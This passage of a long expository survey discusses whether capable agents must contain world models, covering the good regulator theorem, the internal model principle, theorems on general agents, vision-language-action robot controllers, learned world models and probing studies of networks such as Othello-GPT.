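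Di Paolo and Iizuka show why adding a source of goals to a robot doesn't give it goals of its own. They evolved a version of Beer's agent that caught either circles or diamonds, depending on an external signal, and the best agents succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time. Then they added a small oscillating circuit that set the signal according to its own rhythm and what the agent saw. The agent now caught circles on some trials and avoided them on others, so it appeared to be choosing. But the circuit could just as well have set the signal by remote control from another room, so they concluded that the system as a whole had not set its own goals.

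Their preferred model, by Iizuka and Di Paolo, is a simulated wheeled robot that can approach either of two lights. Each of its neurons has one range of activity for approaching light A and another for light B. If a neuron leaves these ranges, its connections change until it returns, much as the homeostat's did. Over 100 trials with both lights present, the robot went to B about 25 times in a row, then to A about 35 times, and then switched back to B. In the middle of a run, it went to the same light wherever the researchers put them, but near a switch its choice depended on their positions. No component stored the preference or controlled when it changed.

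Di Paolo and Iizuka still don't call this robot autonomous. They fixed the ranges in advance, and nothing in the robot would break down if its neurons stayed outside them. They think a designer should instead set up the conditions in which a system can form and sustain its own identity. They leave open whether a system could do this at higher levels without physically building itself. *The FEP and Artificial Agency* (Kiverstein and colleagues, 2022) asks how to engineer agents that are the source of their own values, needs and goals. Machines that physically produce themselves have proved hard to build, so researchers have also tried to create patterns of sensing and movement that sustain themselves.

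## Theorems on whether a capable agent must contain a model

Self-maintenance may explain where an agent's goals come from, but it doesn't explain what the agent needs inside it to achieve them. A robot that succeeds without a model shows only that its task didn't require one, whereas a proof could cover every possible agent. Ashby, who had based an animal's goals on survival, attempted such a proof near the end of his life.

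### Every good regulator

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a system in some state and a regulator whose response, together with that state, determines an outcome. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant and the outcome is a hit or a miss. They call regulation successful if the entropy of the outcome, its uncertainty in bits, is as low as possible. Entropy does not measure whether an outcome is good, so a hunter who always missed would score as well as one who always hit.

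Their theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators makes one fixed response to each state of the system. They call such a regulator a model of the system because its responses are the system's states seen through a mapping. The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose that in some state a regulator sometimes makes a response that leads to one outcome and sometimes a response that leads to another. If it shifted a little probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall, the outcomes would vary less. It therefore wasn't one of the best regulators. In any given state, all the responses that a best regulator uses must lead to the same outcome.
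2. The regulator can then keep one of those responses and drop the others, without changing the outcome. This leaves one response for each state.

Suppose a shopkeeper keeps stock on the pavement under a retractable awning, and it rains on 30 per cent of days. If the awning always stays closed, the stock gets wet on those days, and the entropy of whether the stock gets wet is 0.88 bits. Three other ways of using the awning keep the stock dry every day and reduce the entropy to zero.

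| In rain | In sun | A model of the weather, by the theorem? |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Closed | Yes |
| Open | Open | Yes |
| Open | Decide by tossing a coin | No, because it is "unnecessarily complex" |

The shopkeeper who always leaves the awning open never has to look at the sky, but still counts as a model because the response to each state is fixed. The coin-tosser does just as well without being a model. Conant and Ashby acknowledged such cases and called them needlessly complicated, but their existence makes the word "every" in the paper's title wrong. The theorem also does not support their conclusion that model-making had changed from optional to compulsory for anyone who designs a regulator, or their conclusion that brains must model their surroundings.

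Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. A regulator that passed the state on unchanged would also count as a model of the system, however complicated it was.

### Remembering for an unknown purpose

Wentworth repaired the theorem in stages. He first let the regulator see only data about the system's state. The choices of the simplest optimal regulator then depend only on the posterior, the probabilities it should assign to the possible states given the data. But this shows only that the regulator behaves as if it had computed the posterior.

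To show that the regulator must store the posterior, he split the information into two parts. The regulator receives some data, keeps a summary of it, and then receives further data that determine which decision it faces. By then, the summary is all it has left of the first data.

Imagine a gambler who studies the sky at dawn and then, at noon, is offered a bet on rain. If the offer is always at even odds, the gambler only has to remember whether rain was more likely than not. If the price can vary, the gambler has to remember the probability itself, because any two different estimates call for different answers at some price. For example, a ticket that costs £65 and pays £100 if it rains is worth buying if the dawn estimate was 70 per cent but not if it was 60 per cent.

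The repaired theorem has four conditions:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
- Information arrives in stages, and the regulator must store the earlier part.
- Storage is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can.
- The later information can pose enough different problems that any two different posteriors call for different responses to at least one of them.

Under these conditions, the summary must match the posterior one for one, although the regulator can encode it in any way. The result depends on all four conditions. A gambler with unlimited memory, for example, could store a film of the dawn sky and not work out a probability until noon. The stored summary is a belief about the present state. Like the map robot's floor plan, it is a representation but not a world model, because it doesn't include what would happen after each possible action.

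*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a post from January 2025, extends the 1970 result to regulators with imperfect knowledge. It accepts that such theorems may help characterise agent-like behaviour but reveal nothing about an agent's internal structure.

### The internal model principle

Conant and Ashby considered it primitive for a regulator to correct errors only after they occur. Nerves in a cow's skin detect cold air, and its body starts to produce more heat before its blood cools. If the cow responded only to a fall in blood temperature, it would have to cool a little first. But control engineers found that a regulator that responds only to errors can remove them completely if it contains the right component.

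Let x be the difference between a car's speed and the speed the driver has set, u the push from the cruise control, and d a steady disturbance such as a slope. Leaving out units and the car's mass, the rule is

dx/dt = u + d

Suppose d = 1 and the controller pushes against the error in proportion to its size, with u = −2x. Then x changes at a rate of 1 − 2x and settles at 0.5. It can't settle at zero, because with no error the controller wouldn't push and the slope would move the speed away again. A controller ten times as strong reduces the error to 0.05 but can't remove it. Watt's governor has the same limitation when the load on the engine changes.

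Now add an integrator, a component that adds up the error over time. Call its value z, so that dz/dt = x, and let the controller push with u = −2x − z. Nothing can settle while x differs from zero, because z would still be changing. When x is zero, z must equal 1 to cancel the slope. If the integrator starts at zero while the error is 0.5, the values change like this:

| Time | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
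| Error x | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Integrator z | 0 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

In 1976 the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a general version, the internal model principle. Roughly, if a controller completely removes the error for a whole class of disturbances, and still does so when the system differs slightly from what the designer assumed, it must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances. An integrator is such a copy for constant disturbances, because its output also stays constant when there is no error. If the disturbance instead varies as sin t, the controller with the integrator leaves an error that swings between −0.5 and 0.5. Removing that error requires a component that oscillates at the same rate as the disturbance.

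The words "a whole class" are essential, because if the slope always had a strength of 1, the rule u = −2x − 1 would remove the error without an integrator. On a slope of 2, the same rule would again leave an error of 0.5.

The integrator's value, z, represents the slope. Once the error is gone, the speed reading is the same on a hill as on the flat, and z is the only thing in the controller that still depends on the slope. The controller relies on z, which is wrong for a while whenever the slope changes. However, z stands for only one number and can't be used to predict what the car would do in a lower gear. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that both this principle and the good regulator theorem define an internal model so loosely that systems without one qualify. In his view, a model must make predictions that represent variables in the modelled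 system and that the agent can use to guide its behaviour. The integrator is a borderline case, since the most it can be said to predict is that the slope will stay the same.

### Making an agent choose

The results so far mostly concern an agent with one job, such as keeping a speed constant. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider what an agent must have learned if it can pursue many different goals.

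Their agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states and actions. For each state s and action a, there is a fixed probability P that the next state will be s′. The agent can see which state it is in, it has at least two actions, and it can get from any state to any other. A world model here is an estimate of all these probabilities with a limit on the error. This fits the definition used since the map robot.

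A simple goal is to be in a certain state, or take a certain action, now, at the next step or eventually. An agent can be given a sequence of simple goals to achieve in order, and the number of goals in the sequence is its depth, n. Goals can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The better choice depends on how likely the repair is to work.

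The agent is a policy that can use the whole history so far. It must be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this one must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works or how it was trained.

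They prove that an examiner who can only watch the agent's choices can work out an estimate of every probability, with an error of at most

√(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)))

The proof is a procedure for getting the estimates. Suppose that when a robot presses a lift button, the door opens at once 30 per cent of the time. The examiner doesn't know this figure.

1. The examiner offers the robot two alternatives. In both, it must go to the lift and press the button ten times, leaving and coming back as necessary. It achieves one goal if the door opens at once at most k times, and the other if the door does so more than k times.
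2. The robot must commit itself with its first move, for example by turning left for "at most k" or right for "more than k".
3. The robot can always get back to the lift in the end, so the only uncertainty is how often the door will open. The best possible chance of achieving each goal is then the ordinary probability of that many successes in ten tries.
4. The examiner repeats the offer with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and notes when the robot first turns left.

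| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Right |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

The best possible robot switches at k = 3, so the examiner estimates the probability as 3/10. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch there too, because at every k the worse option's chance of success is well under 90 per cent of the better option's. A robot with a failure rate of 0.4 could turn left at k = 2, which would make the estimate 0.2. The examiner needs only the robot's first move each time, so the robot never has to press the button. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole world model.

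Ten presses make a goal of depth 21, because each press counts as two steps and the first move as one. For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 at depth 11 (five presses) and 0.07 at depth 101 (fifty presses). Longer goals can make up for poor performance. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 901 must still have the probability right to within 0.07. The guarantee is weak for rare events. With a true probability of 0.01, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the allowed error is 0.015, more than the probability itself, so the agent may have learned nothing about the event.

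### Twenty states and five actions

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified form of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states, 5 actions, and up to five possible outcomes for each action in each state. They trained ten agents for each length of training record, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the procedure still worked on average. At depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.066 for those trained on 10,000. At depth 600, the errors were 0.155 and 0.031.

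Each of these agents had learned an explicit model from its training steps and planned with it. The procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment is good evidence that an examiner can extract a model from behaviour alone, even when the agent is far from meeting the theorem's conditions. But it couldn't show that an agent trained without a model component would acquire one.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent needs no world model if all its goals concern the next state. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to lead to the target. Its choices rank the actions but put no limit on any single probability. For example, if it prefers one action to another, their chances of success could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.2 and 0.1. Many of Brooks's simplest behaviours, such as stopping when something is straight ahead, are roughly of this kind.

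Neither theorem settles whether Toto needed its map. When someone pressed a button to send Toto to a landmark, its goal had a depth of one, but reaching it took many steps. The error formula is useless at depth one, and the theorem about immediate goals covers only the next state.

### Randomness, hidden states and uneven skill

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. The agent may now choose at random, provided that its failure rate is below 0.5. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the examiner's two alternatives would always do at least half as well as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing. The procedure still works under these weaker assumptions, but less precisely. For a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the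 allowed error rises from 0.07 to 0.12.

The agent also no longer has to see which state it is in, and the result holds even if every state looks the same to it. This is possible because the goals have no deadline. A robot that wanders at random will eventually press the lift button ten times, even if it can't tell when it has done so, and only its first move has to be right. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result depends heavily on this set-up. If the goals were about what the agent observes, it might not need to know the true probabilities, and a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. The extension therefore shows little about a real robot with poor sensors and limited time.

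His other improvement is more useful. The original proof requires choices between goals that a great many different sequences of successes and failures can satisfy. For k = 3 and ten presses, "at most k" covers 176 sequences. Cifuentes shows that a choice between an unbroken run of successes and an unbroken run of failures is enough, provided the lengths of the two runs are varied. The theorem then requires the agent to be competent at far fewer and simpler goals.

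In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) doubt that any realistic agent is equally competent at everything. They prove that if an imperfect agent acts only on its current state and its goal, no fixed limit below 1 on its failure rate holds for goals of every depth. Small shortfalls build up, so an agent that is 1 per cent less likely than the best agent to complete each step has 37 per cent of the best agent's chance of success after 100 steps and 5 per cent after 300. An examiner therefore can't always get a more accurate model by asking such an agent about longer goals.

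Lu and colleagues certify an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. A web agent, for example, might accurately model what happens when it logs in but be completely wrong about pages it never needs. The certificate compares the estimate recovered from the agent with the transition's true probability, so whoever issues it must already know that probability.

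### Coping with a changed world

A related theorem concerns agents that face new conditions instead of new goals. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must know to keep making good decisions after someone changes the process that produces its data.

Suppose half of a doctor's patients have an illness, and a blood marker is high in 90 per cent of the ill patients and low in 90 per cent of the others. Then everybody receives an injection that makes the marker high. If the illness causes the high marker, a high reading is now uninformative, and the chance of illness is still 50 per cent. If the marker causes the illness, the chance is now 90 per cent for everyone. The records from before the injection would look the same in both cases. A doctor who adjusts correctly to the injection, and to other changes of this kind, must have the direction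 of cause and effect right.

Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of a certain type, the best decisions under a large enough range of such changes determine the causal model of everything that affects the result. If the decisions are slightly worse than the best, the errors in the model grow in proportion to the shortfall. Much like the lift examiner, they mix two changes in varying proportions and find the mixture at which the best decision switches. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to make nearly the best decisions.

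The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as diagnosing a patient. It excludes treating the patient and nearly everything a robot does. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

An agent needs more knowledge to cope with changed conditions than to pursue new goals. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can pursue every goal optimally without knowing which of two things that change at the same moment causes the other, because it needs only the probabilities of the next state for planning, and those are the same either way.

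### A model that an observer ascribes

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, return to agents with a single task. Conant and Ashby's title seems to imply that every successful agent has a model, but researchers have built many that appear to lack one, including Beer's circle-catcher. Virgo and colleagues respond that an observer can always describe a successful agent as having beliefs, although the beliefs may be trivial.

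Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on when a room cools to 20 degrees and off when it warms to 24. The room warms by one degree per step with the heating on and cools by one degree per step with it off. Once the thermostat is working normally, the room is between 20 and 23 degrees whenever the heating is on, and between 21 and 24 whenever it is off. An observer can therefore treat the switch's position as a belief about the temperature, such as "20 to 23" when the heating is on.

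The belief also has to change sensibly. At the next step the room will be between 21 and 24 degrees. If the sensor doesn't report 24, the switch stays on, and "20 to 23" is still true. If it does report 24, the switch goes off, and the new belief, "21 to 24", is also true, though vaguer than the evidence allows. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget in this way, and prove that it can keep itself and its environment within some acceptable set of states if and only if an observer can ascribe to it beliefs that update consistently and always imply that its goal is being met. Their proof covers systems that change in discrete steps without randomness.

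Virgo and colleagues illustrate a trivial model with a doorstop. It does its job well but has only one state, so an observer can ascribe only one unchanging belief to it, that the door is somewhere acceptable and will stay there. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one is at the other extreme, because the beliefs the observer ascribes change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model.

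In this account, the observer chooses where the agent ends, what its goal is and how it achieves it, so the model belongs partly to the observer. Brooks could accept nearly all of this, since he thought intelligence was in the eye of the observer. The account is weaker than the result about general agents, where any examiner who follows the procedure recovers the environment's actual probabilities, within the stated error. But it applies to far more systems, because it requires success at only one task.

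### Recoverable and consulted models

Richens and colleagues discuss Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model and conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. How much this counts against Brooks depends on what it means for an agent to contain a model.

A printed table of several years' tides contains much the same information as Kelvin's tide predictor, the machine that Craik gave as an example of a model. A mathematician could work out the components of the tide from the table, but a sailor who looks up Tuesday's high water uses only one entry. The table contains a recoverable model, meaning that someone could work out from it how the tides behave, whereas the machine has a consulted model, which it uses to produce its answer.

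The theorem about general agents shows only that a model can be recovered from an agent's policy. In principle, the policy could be a long list of first moves, one for each state and goal, and the examiner could recover the lift's probability from it just as easily. Richens and colleagues state that their proof concerns information encoded in the policy, not its use in planning. Brooks objected mainly to a central description that the whole system consults, and the proof does not require one.

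For practical reasons, we can expect a capable agent to contain more than a list of answers. Ten presses of the lift button can turn out in 1,024 ways, and a goal can count any combination of these as success, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible goals about the lift alone. No agent could store a separate answer for each, and the obvious alternative is to calculate the answers from a compact model. Kirsh made a similar point about storing a table of grips for every possible object. This argument from economy isn't part of the proof. The proof requires competence at only a small number of goals, which a list could cover.

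The theorem is a stronger objection to the idea that frequent sensing can replace knowledge. The robot at the lift has to choose left or right before it has pressed the button, and looking at the lift more often won't reveal how the door will behave. If it chooses well across the whole range of offers, it must already have information about the lift from its designer, its training or its evolutionary history, even if it has no central model.

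The theorem does not apply to Brooks's own robots. Genghis and Herbert had a few fixed drives and could not accept a goal, so nobody could have offered them a choice between two. The theorem therefore does not contradict his conclusion that explicit models get in the way of very simple intelligence. It is relevant to his hypothesis about the rest of intelligence, because people accept goals with several steps and alternatives, such as "buy bread, or if the shop is shut, go to the station and meet your sister". An approach meant to cover human intelligence would have to produce agents that handle such requests well, and to the extent that they did, somebody could recover a model from their choices.

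People don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly. Nobody keeps to a fixed failure rate over arbitrary sequences of a hundred steps, and the world isn't fully visible or, in any useful sense, finite. The agents in the 20-state experiment also broke the conditions, and the examiner's procedure still recovered fairly accurate models from them, but they operated in one very small world and already used models to plan. The procedure also can't show whether a person or a machine consults the model it recovers. It gives the same result for an agent that plans and one that looks up the same choices in a list, so telling them apart requires evidence from inside the agent.

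## Learned robot controllers and learned world models

Brooks knew what was inside his robot Allen because he had designed every module. But many of the most capable robot controllers are now neural networks that engineers train on recorded examples, and nobody knows in advance what such a network will contain. Engineers now also have to decide whether to train a network only to act or to predict the world as well.

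### From images and words to movements

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that maps camera images and an instruction, such as "clean up the kitchen", to motor commands. The first was Google's RT-2 in 2023, according to Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*. Its builders took a network that had already learned from images and text on the web, and trained it further on recordings of robots, with each movement written out as text. Most later models for robot arms work roughly like this:

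1. The network receives the current camera images, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints.
2. A large pretrained part, usually with a few billion adjustable numbers, processes the images and words together.
3. A smaller part, often called the action expert, produces an action chunk, which is a short run of future motor commands.
4. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk while the network computes the next one from new images.

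These controllers are trained mostly by imitation. People steer robots by remote control, and training adjusts the network until its action chunks resemble theirs. Physical Intelligence trained its 2024 model π0 on about 10,000 hours of such recordings, and LingBot-VLA was trained on about 20,000 hours in 2026.

RT-2's largest version issued only one to three commands a second. π0 takes 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk of commands. Because each chunk holds many commands, π0 can control a robot at up to 50 commands a second, compared with about 14 if each chunk held only one. But the robot acts on slightly old images until the next chunk is ready.

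Like Brooks's robots, a typical VLA has no explicit map, list of facts or planner, and most VLAs receive only the present observation. However, nobody has to wire a new layer for each new task, because a VLA receives its goal in words, as Shakey did. A VLA is also one trained network, whereas Brooks's group built and tested its layers separately.

This makes a VLA harder to extend safely. Brooks never altered a finished layer, but further training can change the weights that store what a network has already learned. Kadam and Parsa report that attaching an untrained action expert can damage a pretrained network's knowledge of language and objects. One remedy is to stop the action expert's training signal from reaching the pretrained part. In one version of GR00T, its model for humanoid robots, NVIDIA froze the pretrained part completely, as Brooks did with finished layers, but it unfroze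 that part's top four layers in the next version.

VLAs do well on familiar scenes but often badly on slightly different ones. The most widely reported test, LIBERO, is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. OpenVLA and π0 both score above 90 per cent on it, but fell to zero when researchers moved the objects slightly from their training positions. In another study, a new camera viewpoint or starting pose cut success rates from about 95 per cent to under 30, and many models largely ignored the instruction. These models seem to have learned a movement for each scene more than a way of finding the object. The 2025 theorem about general agents has little bearing on policies like these, because they are not competent across many goals.

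### A slow part and a fast part

Large networks are too slow to correct a movement many times a second, so several designs split the work. In GR00T N1, the vision-language part runs 10 times a second and the action part issues 120 commands a second. The action part computes commands in chunks of 16, each of which lasts about 0.13 seconds and takes about half that time to compute. Google's Gemini Robotics runs its large part in a data centre and a smaller one on the robot. The navigation system AsyncVLA tolerates delays of up to six seconds between its remote network and the robot, and it reached its goal among pedestrians without a collision in 85 per cent of trials.

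The three-layer architectures of the 1990s kept slow computation out of the fast loop for the same reason. But GR00T N1 has no planner that searches a map, and its slow part sends the fast part a list of numbers that people can't easily read.

Other designs use intermediate outputs that people can interpret. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to π0 in which a high-level policy turns "clean the kitchen" into steps such as "open the fridge door". These steps don't specify how the arm should grip the handle, so a separate world model generates images of what each camera should see once the step is complete. The main network receives these images along with the current camera images. A robot that had never trained on laundry folded a T-shirt as well as expert operators did on their first attempts by remote control.

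The world model in π0.7 is coarse, since it predicts the result of a step described in words, not of a particular motor command. The main network can also work without the images the world model generates, because Ai and colleagues left them out of some training examples at random.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon, introduced in October 2026, goes further in Shakey's direction. According to Kadam and Parsa, it controls robot arms by planning the task and then writing and running control code. Google has not published the method, so it is unclear how much of the planning relies on a model of the scene.

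### Trying out actions in a learned model

Shakey's programmers wrote its model by hand, whereas a learned world model gets its rules from recordings. One common design has two parts. An encoder compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, z, and a predictor, g, estimates the next z from the current z and an action, a. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the prediction error over many recorded steps:

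error = ‖g(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖²

Predicting z instead of the whole next image lets the model ignore irrelevant detail, such as the pattern of a tablecloth. But if the encoder turned every image into the same numbers, the model could predict z perfectly, but the predictions would be useless. Designers therefore add another requirement, such as being able to reconstruct the original image from z.

To choose an action, the program tries many action sequences in the model, picks the one with the best predicted result, carries out its first action and starts again from a new image. In a made-up example, z is just the distance from a block to its target, initially 10 centimetres. The model has learned that a weak push moves the block 2 centimetres and a strong push moves it 5.

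| Sequence tried in the model | Predicted distance left |
|---|---|
| Weak, weak | 6 cm |
| Strong, weak | 3 cm |
| Strong, strong | 0 cm |

The robot makes the first strong push, but the table is slippery and the block moves 7 centimetres. If the robot carried on with the plan, the block would end up 4 centimetres past the target. Instead, the robot looks again and sees that the block has 3 centimetres left to go. It tries out possible next pushes in the model and chooses a weak one, which the model predicts will bring the block closest to the target. The block slides 2.8 centimetres and stops 0.2 centimetres short. The model's prediction is wrong both times, but the robot still succeeds because it looks between pushes, as Brooks advised.

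In 2025 Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta tested a planner of this kind on real robot arms. They trained the encoder on more than a million hours of video and the predictor on under 62 hours of robot recordings, and gave the robot a picture of the goal. The arm picked up and placed a cup in 80 per cent of trials and a box in 65 per cent, in laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. The program needed about 16 seconds to choose each action, which is much faster than the Stanford Cart but too slow to react to sudden events such as a falling object.

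An agent can also use a model only for practice. In the 2022 DayDreamer project, a four-legged robot learned to stand up and walk in about an hour. Its policy trained on sequences generated by a world model that the robot was learning at the same time. The finished policy acts directly on the output of the encoder and its memory, without simulating alternatives first. In *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), Chu, Zhang and colleagues propose that a single agent should switch between modes like these, using fast one-step predictions for routine movement and simulating several steps ahead when it has to compare courses of action.

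### Policies trained with and without prediction

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) explains how acting and predicting are related. In a hypothetical set of 100 recordings of people at a door, they push and it opens in 72, push and it sticks in 8, pull and it opens in 2, and pull and it sticks in 18.

- A policy predicts the action, so it learns to push 80 per cent of the time.
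- A forward model predicts the result of an action. It learns that the door opens 90 per cent of the time after a push and 10 per cent after a pull.
- An inverse model infers the action from the result. If the door opened, the chance that somebody pushed it is 97 per cent.

All three figures can be calculated from the same table of counts, but a network trained only to imitate needs just the first. That figure would be the same even if pulling always opened the door. World-action models therefore learn to predict future video and actions together, usually starting from a network that already generates video.

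In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested which part of this helps by comparing four versions of one model. The versions differed in whether they learned to predict video during training and whether they generated future video while controlling the robot. The table shows the percentage of successful trials on LIBERO and on RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-armed tasks.

| Predicts video in training | Generates video while acting | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
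|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 91.8 | 97.6 |
| Yes | Yes, together with the actions | 90.6 | 98.5 |
| Yes | Yes, before the actions | 91.3 | 98.0 |
| No | No | 83.8 | 93.5 |

Learning to predict the future during training clearly improved performance, but generating that future while acting had almost no effect. On a real towel-folding task, the version trained without prediction succeeded only 10 per cent of the time. Skipping video generation cut the time to compute a chunk of actions from 810 milliseconds, in the slowest version, to 190.

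All four versions started from the same pretrained video generator, so the comparison measures only the value of continuing to predict video on robot data, not of prediction in general. π0.5, a VLA that Physical Intelligence had pretrained on large amounts of robot data, folded towels best. Enough robot data may make up for a lack of explicit prediction, at least on one task. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, takes these results as a reason to use prediction where it informs decisions, but not as proof of a universal rule.

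Six months later, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) found in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* that Yuan and colleagues' simulated tests had been too easy to show what prediction contributes during action. They compared two models that had the same architecture and training budget but differed in whether the part that chooses actions could use the part that predicts the future.

| Test | With the future | Without it |
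|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.75 | 96.85 |
| Changes such as new lighting, camera angle or layout | 67.72 | 53.75 |
| Ten demonstrations per task | 96.95 | 88.50 |
| New tasks, seen only on video | 69.90 | 5.90 |
| New tasks, never seen | 6.25 | 2.10 |

The two models performed almost equally on familiar tasks, as Yuan and colleagues had found. The gap was largest on tasks that the models had been trained on only through video, without motor commands. Only the model that used its predictions while acting could translate that video into movement. Both models failed almost completely at tasks that were not in their training data.

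Zhou and colleagues then asked how clear the predicted future has to be. A video generator starts from random noise and refines it into frames over several passes, here ten. On one group of LIBERO tasks, a single pass over pure noise beat the model without future prediction by 8 to 90 points, and the other nine passes added at most 1.8. The useful part therefore seems to be the network's internal activity leading up to a prediction, and the robot doesn't need to generate a finished picture of the future.

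DreamZero, another world-action model from 2026, has produced one of the stronger results on physical robots. Kadam and Parsa report that it trained on about 500 hours of varied robot data and made more than twice as much progress as leading VLAs on unseen tasks in unfamiliar surroundings. It produces about seven chunks a second, and after each one it replaces its predicted images with real ones so its errors don't accumulate.

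### Looking inside trained networks

Performance can show that training a network to predict is useful, but not what a network has learned when it wasn't trained to predict. Researchers use probes and interventions to investigate what such a network has learned.

A probe is a small program trained to read some fact about the world from a network's internal activity. If it succeeds on new cases, the activity at least varies with that fact. But the network may not use this information, and a powerful probe may compute the fact itself, so researchers also try the probe on an untrained network. In an intervention, they change the activity so that the probe reads a different fact, then check whether the network behaves as though that fact were true. If it does, the information affects behaviour in the way a representation should. An intervention can still mislead if it creates activity that never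 occurs in normal operation.

Kenneth Li and colleagues used both methods in 2022 on Othello-GPT, a network they had trained to continue games of Othello. It received each game only as a list of moves, without the board or the rules. After training on about 20 million randomly played games, its top choice was illegal about once in 10,000 moves. It did almost as well on games that began with an opening move missing from its training data, so it can't simply have memorised games.

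A probe identified the contents of each square from the network's activity with an error under 2 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for an untrained network. When Li and colleagues edited the activity to change a disc on this internal board, the network's predictions mostly switched to moves that were legal on the edited board, even when no real game could reach that board. This is good evidence that the network uses a representation of the board, although it was not explicitly trained to form one.

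Li's successful probes were small neural networks. Simpler probes, which only add up weighted activity, did much worse. Neel Nanda and colleagues found out why in 2023. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to that player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m × t equals +1, and no weighted sum of m and t can reproduce that product. Simple probes for m worked very well. A probe can therefore fail because researchers trained it to detect the wrong fact.

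The internal board describes the present position. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for something closer to planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a puzzle impossible to solve. The agent had learned by trial and error and had no component for predicting the world, but its network performed several rounds of internal computation before each move.

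For each square of a Sokoban puzzle, Bush and colleagues trained probes to read from the network's activity which way the agent would later step onto the square and which way it would push a box from it. The probes revealed whole routes before the agent had moved. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network often corrected them over further rounds of computation. When the researchers changed the activity to represent a different route, the agent usually followed it. The agent had no built-in planner, but training produced something that works a lot like one. However, Sokoban is a small world with fixed rules, and the network's grid-shaped layout suits it.

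Models that form in this way can also be patchy. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks almost always proposed a legal next turn, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from their behaviour contained streets that don't exist, some of which passed over other streets. When they forced one network to take a detour at 1 per cent of its turns, it completed only about two-thirds of its journeys, down from nearly all. They also found that networks trained on random Othello games had more accurate internal models than networks trained on championship games, probably because random play covers far more positions. Good performance on ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence that a network's model is complete.

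Some world-action models for robots learn to predict video but act from the current image alone. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) points out that these designs rest on the untested assumption that the part that chooses actions uses what the shared network has learned about the future. Testing this would require changing the learned information and seeing whether the robot's movements change, because a probe could show only that the information is present.

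### Brooks on touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks argued that companies hoping to teach robots skilled hand movements from video are collecting the wrong data. He describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are anaesthetised, she fumbles and takes about four times as long, although she can still see. Each fingertip has about 1,000 touch receptors, and video records none of what they detect.

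Brooks also rejects the usual reply that large networks can learn anything from enough raw data. He argues that the successes with speech, images and text all relied on engineers first preparing the data in a suitable form. For example, speech systems typically cut sound into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and separate the frequencies before learning starts. Engineers have no comparable tradition of recording and replaying touch.

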